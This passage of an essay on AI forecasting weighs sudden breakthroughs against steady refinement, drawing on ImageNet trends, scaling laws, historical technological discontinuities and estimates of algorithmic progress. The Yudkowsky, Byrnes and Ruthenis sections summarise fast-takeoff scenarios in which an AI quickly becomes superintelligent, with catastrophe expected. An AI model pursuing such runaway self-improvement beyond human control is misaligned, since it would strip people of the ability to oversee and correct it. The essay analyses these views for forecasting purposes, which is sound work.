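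| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

Before AlexNet, the error rate in the ImageNet contest was falling by 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points in one year, equal to 3.9 years of progress at that pace, which put it about 2.9 years ahead of the trend. If the trend is instead treated as a constant percentage fall, AlexNet was about 4.1 years ahead. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on a single year of earlier progress and the organisers changed some of the categories in 2012. AI Impacts examined the same contest and also found no jump of ten years or more.

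The last column is better evidence for the breakthrough view than the jump itself. The error rate had been falling by 9% a year, and after 2012 it fell by between 29% and 46% a year. A forecast based on the old trend would have been far too high by 2015. But reaching the 2015 error rate took several more years of work after AlexNet, which accounts for 42% of the fall between 2011 and 2015 when measured in percentage points and only 23% when measured in proportional reductions. Supporters of the breakthrough view can fairly reply that none of the later work would have helped the hand-designed systems, and no way of dividing the credit accounts for that.

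AlexNet mostly used old methods. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a layered network with a similar structure by 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. AlexNet added some newer techniques, such as switching off random parts of the network during training so that it would not depend too heavily on any of them. The larger changes were in data and hardware. ImageNet supplied far more labelled pictures than earlier researchers had, and graphics chips made the computation practical. Krizhevsky trained the network on two gaming cards in five to six days.

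AlexNet was also not the first convolutional network to win a contest. In 2011 a Swiss group led by Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained convolutional networks on graphics chips and won a contest in recognising traffic signs. Anyone following that contest would have had about a year's notice. The methods developed almost continuously, but the scores that most people watched jumped. In 2012 a neglected line of research overtook the favoured one once there was enough data and computing power for it to work well, and those who expect another break mostly expect something similar.

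### Small changes in design, large changes in ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known version of the argument for a sudden break. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same general plan, and the human brain is only three or four times larger. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to something like a chimpanzee, but only a few million more to produce humans who can build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky argues that a modest change in design can therefore produce an enormous change in what a mind can do.

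He has also used the nuclear chain reaction as a model of self-improvement. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium releases, on average, 0.99 more. One neutron then leads to about 100 in total, and the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the reaction keeps growing, and after 1,000 generations there are about 21,000 neutrons for each one at the start. An AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical version of this scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. On this account, today's methods lack whatever would make improvement self-sustaining.

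Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated Yudkowsky on the point, replies that chimpanzees were never under evolutionary pressure to be good at technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused potential. AI developers pursue useful abilities all the time and should pick up most of that potential early. The reactor example also shows that an abrupt change in output can be predicted from the right measurement. As Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they plotted their neutron measurements and correctly predicted which layer would make it self-sustaining.

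Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Yudkowsky that the advance will be sudden but doesn't think it depends on self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the decisive step has already happened. That step is the discovery of what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he thinks people have and language models don't. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer sheet. He takes it to be a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and the brain's design has to fit in a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

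Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to what people already know but no further. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. His test for what is missing is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help.

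He expects the new method to reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, training included. He estimates that getting from the first sign that the method matters to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years, and he wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away. He concedes that profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for long, though he names exceptions, including wheels on suitcases.

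A detailed reply posted beneath the essay accepts that a new paradigm may come but disputes how fast it would advance. It argues that somebody will first build a weaker version, which will need far more computing than the mature one, and will probably combine it with language models to get results sooner. Progress from the new paradigm would then become part of the existing trend, perhaps bending it. The reply also questions the use of a favourite example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess from scratch. Judging by the training record of a closely related program, going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing. A developer that quadrupled the computing used in its training runs every year would need two and a half to four years to cover that range.

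Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, something that takes years to fix yet doesn't stop early versions from being impressive, and he can't think what it would be. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), he also argues that the long run of efficiency gains in language models comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, and would not recur in a brain-like system. The bottleneck proposed in the reply to Byrnes is efficiency itself, since the first brain-like system might need a thousand times the computing that a brain uses. Both positions are plausible guesses, since nobody has built such a system. The case for a jump rests mainly on Byrnes's reading of how the cortex works, a question he admits neuroscientists have not settled.

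### What language models may lack

Thane Ruthenis made a more testable argument in *A Bear Case* (2025), which is bearish about language models but bullish about AI in general. He proposed that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions appeared in its training data, and problems very similar to those. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at another that a person would find equally easy. He thought language models lacked two things. One is agency, the ability to stay on course through a long task after it has moved well away from anything familiar. The other is the ability to tell a good idea from a bad one, which users supply without noticing when they pick the sensible reading of a vague answer.

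He expected that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings where a computer can check the answer, but that this reliability would not carry over to other settings. He also expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The one exception he named in advance was that if AI "solved" mathematics, his other predictions might fail too.

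Recent results in mathematics count against this forecast. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Willison (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. That month Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, still judged AI models to be nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians, and listed an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude among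 the year's results. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

These results are hard to attribute to generous readings of vague text, because OpenAI released proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Models have also improved at long tasks. Ruthenis wrote in 2025 that models were as bad at agency as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5, but by 2026 the best agents had reached the upper end of METR's test.

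Part of Ruthenis's argument still holds. People chose the ten problems, and Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many others it had tried and failed to solve. Work is also easiest to check in mathematics, so success there doesn't refute Ruthenis's claim that training will fail to carry over to work that is hard to check. It doesn't refute Byrnes either, whose test was a company rather than a theorem, though his comparison of language models to ordinary research tools such as search engines now seems to underrate them badly. Ruthenis doesn't specify the method that would supply what is missing. He thinks it might be a slight change to existing models or something quite new, says it will probably arrive in the 2030s, and expects catastrophe within a year of it.

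Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, later co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore says the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

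Sutskever thinks the missing piece is generalisation. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, but it had no time to prepare them for algebra or coding, which they still learn from far less data than a model needs. He infers that a better way of learning exists and that people use it.

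Part of it may be what researchers call a value function. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands of steps towards an answer and receives one grade at the end, which applies to every step. A value function estimates progress along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks this would make training more efficient but wouldn't close the gap. He says he has views on the deeper principle but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess the most important part of his argument.

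The new method would supply a learner rather than a finished expert, like a brilliant 15-year-old who could go and learn any job. Sutskever expects its makers to release it gradually, although fast economic growth might follow. He argues that finding the method need not take the largest computers, since AlexNet needed two graphics chips and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people came to trust the transformer only as it kept working at larger scales, and asked how a small company would know which of its fifty ideas was the next one. Sutskever answered that his company is closer to its rivals in computing for research than in budget, because they spend much of theirs on serving customers, and that a different approach can be shown to work without the largest scale. The transformer's history suggests that good ideas take little computing to try but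 a lot to confirm. Scaling also had more gains left than he suggested, if gw is right that OpenAI's rapid gains in text prediction in early 2026 came largely from a return to larger training runs.

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, regards language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University (2026), which reported on a lecture he gave there. In his view, they lack a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. A robot with one could predict that pushing a cup would knock it off the table, and try another plan instead. His proposed design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns from video and other sensor data. It predicts a simplified description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable detail such as the movement of every leaf. Smith (2025) reports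 that AMI Labs is also pursuing persistent memory.

LeCun does not expect human-level systems to arrive suddenly. He told MIT Technology Review that huge conceptual advances were still missing and that such systems would not come within a year or two. His claims about current models are weaker because he overstates their limits. At a 2026 conference he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real-world signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). But in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation is tidier than a factory, and a 61% success rate would be far too low for a household robot, so LeCun may still be right that a different design would do much better. The main counterargument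 is that developers can keep adding video and action data to existing models, in which case world models could arrive as one more improvement.

### Would a new method arrive as a jump?

A new method can completely replace an old one without a jump in performance. Cars were a new method of transport, but early ones were only a little better than horses for most journeys. Inventors tend to work on a promising but poor prototype for years, and customers switch at about the point where it becomes slightly better than what they have, so the abrupt change in design brings little change in performance.

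Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies similar reasoning to AI to dispute the belief that human-level AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a probability of *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a one-in-four chance within three. The estimate is crude because it uses no information about AI except a date, but it is enough to show that needing a breakthrough does not imply that human-level AI is decades away.

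Alexander also argues that when language models stop improving, a new paradigm would probably take over and progress would continue at the same rate. He expects companies to avoid gambling on new methods while the old one still repays investment, then to try the existing alternatives once it stops. ImageNet is a difficult case for this argument. The best hand-designed entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, so the old approach had apparently stalled. The new approach started several years ahead of it and then improved much faster.

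Alexander's own explanation of the delays also suggests that progress could be sudden. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat because the data centres now exist. If so, a method that worked on a few chips could move to hundreds of thousands of them almost at once, and a 300-fold increase in computing that would otherwise take years could happen in a single training run. Whether the result looked like a jump would depend on who developed the method. If a large developer found it and mixed it into existing models from the start, the gains would probably appear gradually. A small group working on a method that few others took seriously, as with convolutional networks in 2011, could surprise nearly everyone with its first large run.

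## The case that AI advances by steady refinement

People who expect steady refinement accept that a neglected idea can surprise nearly everyone, as convolutional networks did in 2012. They argue that such surprises become rarer and smaller as more people and money enter a field, because someone soon finds any large gain that is easy to reach. They also point out that the return on computing power, the biggest input, has followed a regular pattern for years. If they are right, extending the current trend gives a good forecast even when nobody can name the improvements that will keep it going.

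### What ten times more computing buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes. They found that pretraining loss fell in a regular way as they increased the computing, the data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Researchers call such a pattern a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

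loss = E + A ÷ C^a

C is the computing used in training. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the excess loss, and the exponent *a* determines how fast it shrinks. Each time C grows by a given factor, the excess loss shrinks by a fixed proportion, so it falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and data:

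loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, according to *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies the same formula to models of particle collisions. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer divides a computing budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the excess loss falls as the budget grows, with an exponent of αβ ÷ (α + β), or about 0.154. Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the excess loss by about 30%.

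Suppose a model has a loss of 2.20 on text whose floor is 1.70.

| Computing | Excess loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.87 | 6.5 |

The first tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.15 and the third by only 0.07, so steady progress requires computing to keep multiplying. A developer that quadruples its computing every year cuts the excess loss by about 19% a year, even without new ideas.

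Scaling laws also let developers predict the results of large training runs from small ones. They train a series of cheap models, fit a line to the losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a model that costs thousands of times more, before paying to train it. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But small errors grow over a long extrapolation. If the true exponent is 0.14 and a developer assumes 0.15 when planning a millionfold increase in computing, it will need 2.7 times as much computing as planned to reach the expected loss.

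The form of the law has lasted better than its original numbers. Kaplan's team advised developers to increase model size much faster than data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to show it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of computing but a quarter as much data. Developers had been building models too large for their data, and correcting this mistake made training more efficient.

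Researchers still find approximate power laws in new training runs, including those in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the exact curve depends on which runs they include and the range of compute those runs cover. Many researchers also came to distrust laws based on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced much of this unreliability to poorly tuned training settings. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

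The smallest of these models train in under an hour on one graphics chip. Lourie and colleagues used such experiments to settle where certain layers should go in a transformer, a question that had taken the field years to answer. This supports the case for refinement, because such small tests let many people find small improvements and judge which will still help at larger scale. The team still warns against relying on the exact values of extrapolated losses.

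### Why a worse version usually comes first

A scaling law describes what happens to one method as its inputs grow, so it can't rule out a much better method. Paul Christiano's argument for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) also covers new methods. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do the thing itself, so we should expect somebody to build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first.

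The argument assumes that many people are trying to build the technology, that a worse version is easier to build, and that the worse version is almost as useful. When all three conditions hold, somebody sells the worse version first and the better one arrives as a modest improvement. Scott Alexander restates the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writing that if you can build something impressive now, you could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier.

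Competition makes the first condition more likely to hold. Suppose a change in training would double the value of a company's models and would cost $10 million to find. Perhaps nobody in a small academic field would look for it, but when several companies are spending billions on the same goal, each has a strong reason to look, and whoever finds it first gains only a short lead. The remaining improvements are mostly small, expensive or hard to find, so a company could leap far ahead only by exploiting a large one that all its rivals had missed.

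Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano recognises. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction is not a slightly weaker atomic bomb, so the second and third conditions fail. Yudkowsky suggests that self-improving AI would have a similar threshold. Christiano replies that weaker systems will already be improving AI, but more slowly.

One reader of his essay proposed a different exception, a new algorithm that changes how fast the work grows with the size of a problem. Finding duplicates in a list of a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, but sorting the list first reduces that to roughly 20 million. If AI developers are solving some crucial problem the slow way, a better algorithm could produce an enormous gain at once. Christiano answered that he knew of no case like this with a significant economic impact, and that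 he would change his view a lot if such cases were common. The objection deserves more weight now than it did in 2018, because the gains from some improvements to language models have turned out to depend on scale.

Continuous progress in this sense can be very fast. On Christiano's "slow" path, the world economy doubles within four years. He also thinks AI slightly short of the most powerful kind would already transform the world, so the upheaval would start earlier than with a sudden leap.

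### Large jumps in the history of technology

If Christiano is right, large leaps should be rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. The broadest test of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, greatly expanded up to 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have made such leaps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties. They then chose measures with usable historical data, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

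Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events produced a robust jump (a clear departure from an established trend) of more than a hundred years.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
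| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
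| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps were in qualities that few people had been trying to maximise. The German army built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and sacrificed accuracy and payload for range. Its shells rose 25 miles into the air, and earlier guns may have fallen far short of that because nobody had thought the trade worthwhile. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss.

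Grace found the same pattern across the whole survey. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. None of the six measures close to a product's main purpose, such as the cotton one worker could clean in a day, had a jump of a hundred years' progress. We would expect this from Christiano's argument, because producers compete on what buyers want.

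Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aeroplanes then became faster every year, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump.

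Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. This share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might jump. The average chance of such a jump was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly one in fifty over twenty years. Large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, and smaller steps accounted for the other 86%.

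Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each after brief reading. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not, and he rated 12 of the discontinuities as big. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be about 10% of technologies. This sample avoids the survey's main bias, but the results depend more on one person's judgement.

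Sempere's yearly rate shows how unstable these figures are. Among technologies with a big jump, the first jump took an average of 1,055 years to arrive, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and started counting no earlier than 1750, the average wait fell to 88 years and the rate rose to about 1%. The rate therefore changes tenfold depending on how many pre-industrial centuries one includes, and the modern figure is more relevant to AI.

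### Does the base rate apply to AI?

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it treats the question as open. Some people expect a jump because intelligence may have a simple core, but its researchers reply that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Others expect one because AI will speed up AI research, and the researchers reply that feedback loops are common and seldom run fast enough to dominate everything else. This second reply is weak now that AI does a growing share of AI research, and forecasters should measure the strength of that loop directly.

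Neither of the survey's two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, had a ten-year jump, but two trends are too few to establish much, and the ten-year threshold is coarse for AI. Suppose the length of task an AI agent can complete is growing by a factor of 6.3 a year. A ten-year jump would multiply that length by about 100 million, from two hours to more than 20,000 years. A two-year jump would raise it from two hours to about 80, which would transform many occupations, but the survey would not have recorded a two-year jump in any technology. The base rate is therefore reasonable evidence against an overnight leap to unlimited ability, but provides little evidence about leaps of two or three years.

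Sudden increases in spending caused some past technological jumps. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had previously spent on developing explosives. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated how far ahead a secret AI project on that scale could have been around 2020. It might have cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. But the computing used in training was growing more than tenfold a year, so even this project would have been slightly under four years ahead. Open projects are now much larger, so a secret one could not outspend them by nearly as much.

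Thresholds are harder to dismiss. An agent that can do 95% of a job may be as commercially useless as an aeroplane that can fly 95% of the way across an ocean. Its speed and knowledge could improve for years with little effect, then matter all at once when it became reliable enough to work alone. AI Impacts gives the similar example of self-driving cars that become far better than people at noticing bicycles before they are safe enough for general use. It replies that this happens whenever one technology replaces another, so the low base rate already accounts for it. People can also use an incomplete machine as an assistant, which softens the threshold. This works well for most office work, but a human partner adds less to a system that monitors its surroundings and acts faster than any supervisor could follow.

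Sempere put the chance of a large robust jump in AI at 30%, three times his general estimate. If AI is that kind of technology, he put the rate at perhaps 2% a year. He says he drew on forecasting experience and had no principled method for the adjustment. It seems fair to treat the survey as a starting point that evidence about AI can easily change.

### New methods on an old trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects a paradigm change to cause only a few months of confusion before progress resumes at the old rate. He also expects growth in the number of researchers to offset the difficulty of finding new ideas, keeping the time between major advances roughly constant.

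The best precedent for this kind of continuity is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is a doubling every two years for 53 years. Over that period, engineers changed the materials, the shape of the transistor and the light used to print it. Each method had limits, and people repeatedly predicted that the trend would end.

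Transistors, like early cars, show that a new technology can replace an older one without a leap in performance. Sempere notes that MOSFETs, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, were worse than the older bipolar type for their first few years. They took over because engineers could make them much smaller.

Moore's law is a less comforting precedent when progress is measured by clock speed instead of transistor count. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also allowed chips to run at ever higher clock speeds. Then heat became a problem, and clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second while transistor counts kept rising. Chipmakers turned to putting many processors on each chip, but software that could not divide its work among them gained much less than before. The growth in transistor counts also lasted partly because thousands of semiconductor firms used Moore's law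 as a shared timetable. AI developers compete on capability but have no such timetable.

Reasoning models are the most recent test of this view. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls them arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their period, but still considers their arrival very continuous. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1-preview. Greenblatt adds that developers usually test a new method on small models first, which spreads its gains over time. He grants that large training runs happen only occasionally and can make progress jumpier.

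The prototype shows that methods developed gradually inside one company, but it gave outsiders little warning, and the released models did not simply continue the old trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been 16 points too low after two years, a gap equal to 2.7 years of progress at the earlier rate. This counts against Alexander's claim that a new paradigm would continue at the same rate. It counts less against extrapolation in general, because progress since the change has again been close to a straight line.

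Greenblatt's forecast shows that someone can expect continuity in most respects and still think a trend break is quite likely. He gives roughly a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough will take AI from well below very powerful to very powerful over about a month. He gives about a 40% chance that very powerful AI will arrive during a period, perhaps a short one, in which a new method from the previous year has made progress substantially faster.

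### What a smooth curve can hide

Critics of steady refinement complain that its supporters choose their curves after the fact, when anyone can find a measure on which an event looks continuous. One commenter on Sempere's post gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, which took governments by surprise even though case numbers followed a smooth curve. Alexander's restatement of Christiano's argument includes a graph of British economic output on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to see. The choice of curve can matter a great deal. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a trend that assumes steady or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

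The objection is stronger against histories than against predictions made in advance. Kaplan's team published its scaling laws in January 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 that May, and its loss stayed close to the predicted trend at a much larger scale. Researchers have since made many such forecasts. A supporter of steady refinement can answer the critics by naming the measure and the expected value beforehand, as Christiano has offered to do for revenue and benchmark scores.

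A good forecast of loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. In 2020, no one could have told from the graph at what loss a model would write working programs or break into computer networks. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how a smooth overall loss curve can conceal abrupt changes. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped steeply over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. Many of these drops came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. Adding them up reproduced the smooth curve.

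This result supports both sides. An ability that depends on thousands of separate patterns should improve gradually, because the drops average out, while one that depends on a few rare patterns could appear quickly. But when Wang and colleagues repeated a run from a different random starting point, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time. They also sped up the fall in loss by 11% by giving more weight to text that the model was about to learn. So sudden learning can be predictable, at least to someone who has already watched a similar model learn the same thing.

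Pachocki offers a broader reason to trust loss, arguing that most AI methods merely harness intelligence that comes from better prediction. Work cited by Lourie and colleagues gives this some experimental support, showing that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if their designs differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. The need for identical data is a serious limitation, because Patel and Han attribute most recent pretraining progress to better data. Lourie's earlier work also found that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve reliably with scale. So although loss is a good guide to a model's general strength, it is a poor way to predict when a particular skill will appear.

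The most serious objection is that a steady trend may depend on inventions that could stop coming. In Hoffmann's formula, the data term makes up about 55% of the excess loss when a computing budget is split in the best way between model size and data. If developers ran out of useful new text, a larger model could remove at most the other 45%. To go further, they would need something outside the formula, such as synthetic data or a method that learns more from each example. A supporter of the breakthrough view could reasonably call that a new invention, even if the trend on the graph continued unbroken.

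Supporters reply that a large field produces many candidate inventions, so the trend does not depend on any one of them. Moore's law lasted for decades this way, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The AI trend has likewise depended on rapid growth in researchers, computing and money, none of which can multiply indefinitely. It could slow when that growth slows, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to make up the difference.

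## Whether efficiency gains came from a few inventions or many

Developers need far less computing than they did in 2012 to train a language model to a given standard. Researchers who measured inventions one at a time found that most of the gain they could explain up to 2023 came from one new network design and one correction to the way developers sized their models. Forecasters usually draw the improvement as a smooth exponential curve, which suggests a steady supply of small inventions, but the gain from these two changes grew smoothly because the amount of computing used in training did.

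### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each one's size, training data, publication date and loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. They then fitted Hoffmann's scaling law to these results, leaving out the floor and adding a yearly improvement:

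loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−ht)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. The constants g and h determine how much the loss shrinks each year with N and D fixed. The team also estimated how much the loss shrinks as N and D grow, so it could convert a year of better methods into an equivalent amount of computing. The computing needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

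That rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, though later papers usually quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. The computing used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so better methods supplied about two-fifths of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

The curve is smooth because the formula holds g and h constant, which makes the best fit an exponential even if all the real progress happened in two or three bursts. Ho and colleagues tested for a single lasting change of pace, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, showed a pronounced difference, but they had too little data to detect smaller changes. They also called the extrapolation to 22,000 naive, since no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000.

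The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, for example, the fit will understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to time. The fitted exponent for data is only about 0.04, while Hoffmann's experiments gave 0.28. By Whitfill's first-pass estimate, the fit could overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Taken literally, that would make the halving time six years instead of eight months.

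Such a slow rate is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons of models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. He estimates that this implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to the original: a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold based on the falling price of open models.

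Other methods give much faster rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and its headline rate corresponds to a halving time of two months. The level chosen can matter as much as the method. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months for models that reach 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for those that reach 88%. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, including improvements made after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The evidence for rapid improvement is good, but these rates don't show how many inventions produced it.

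### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000 figure by experiment. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component for an alternative and measuring the effect. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain for each swap.

| Improvement | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
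| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are as training proceeds | Under 1.05 |

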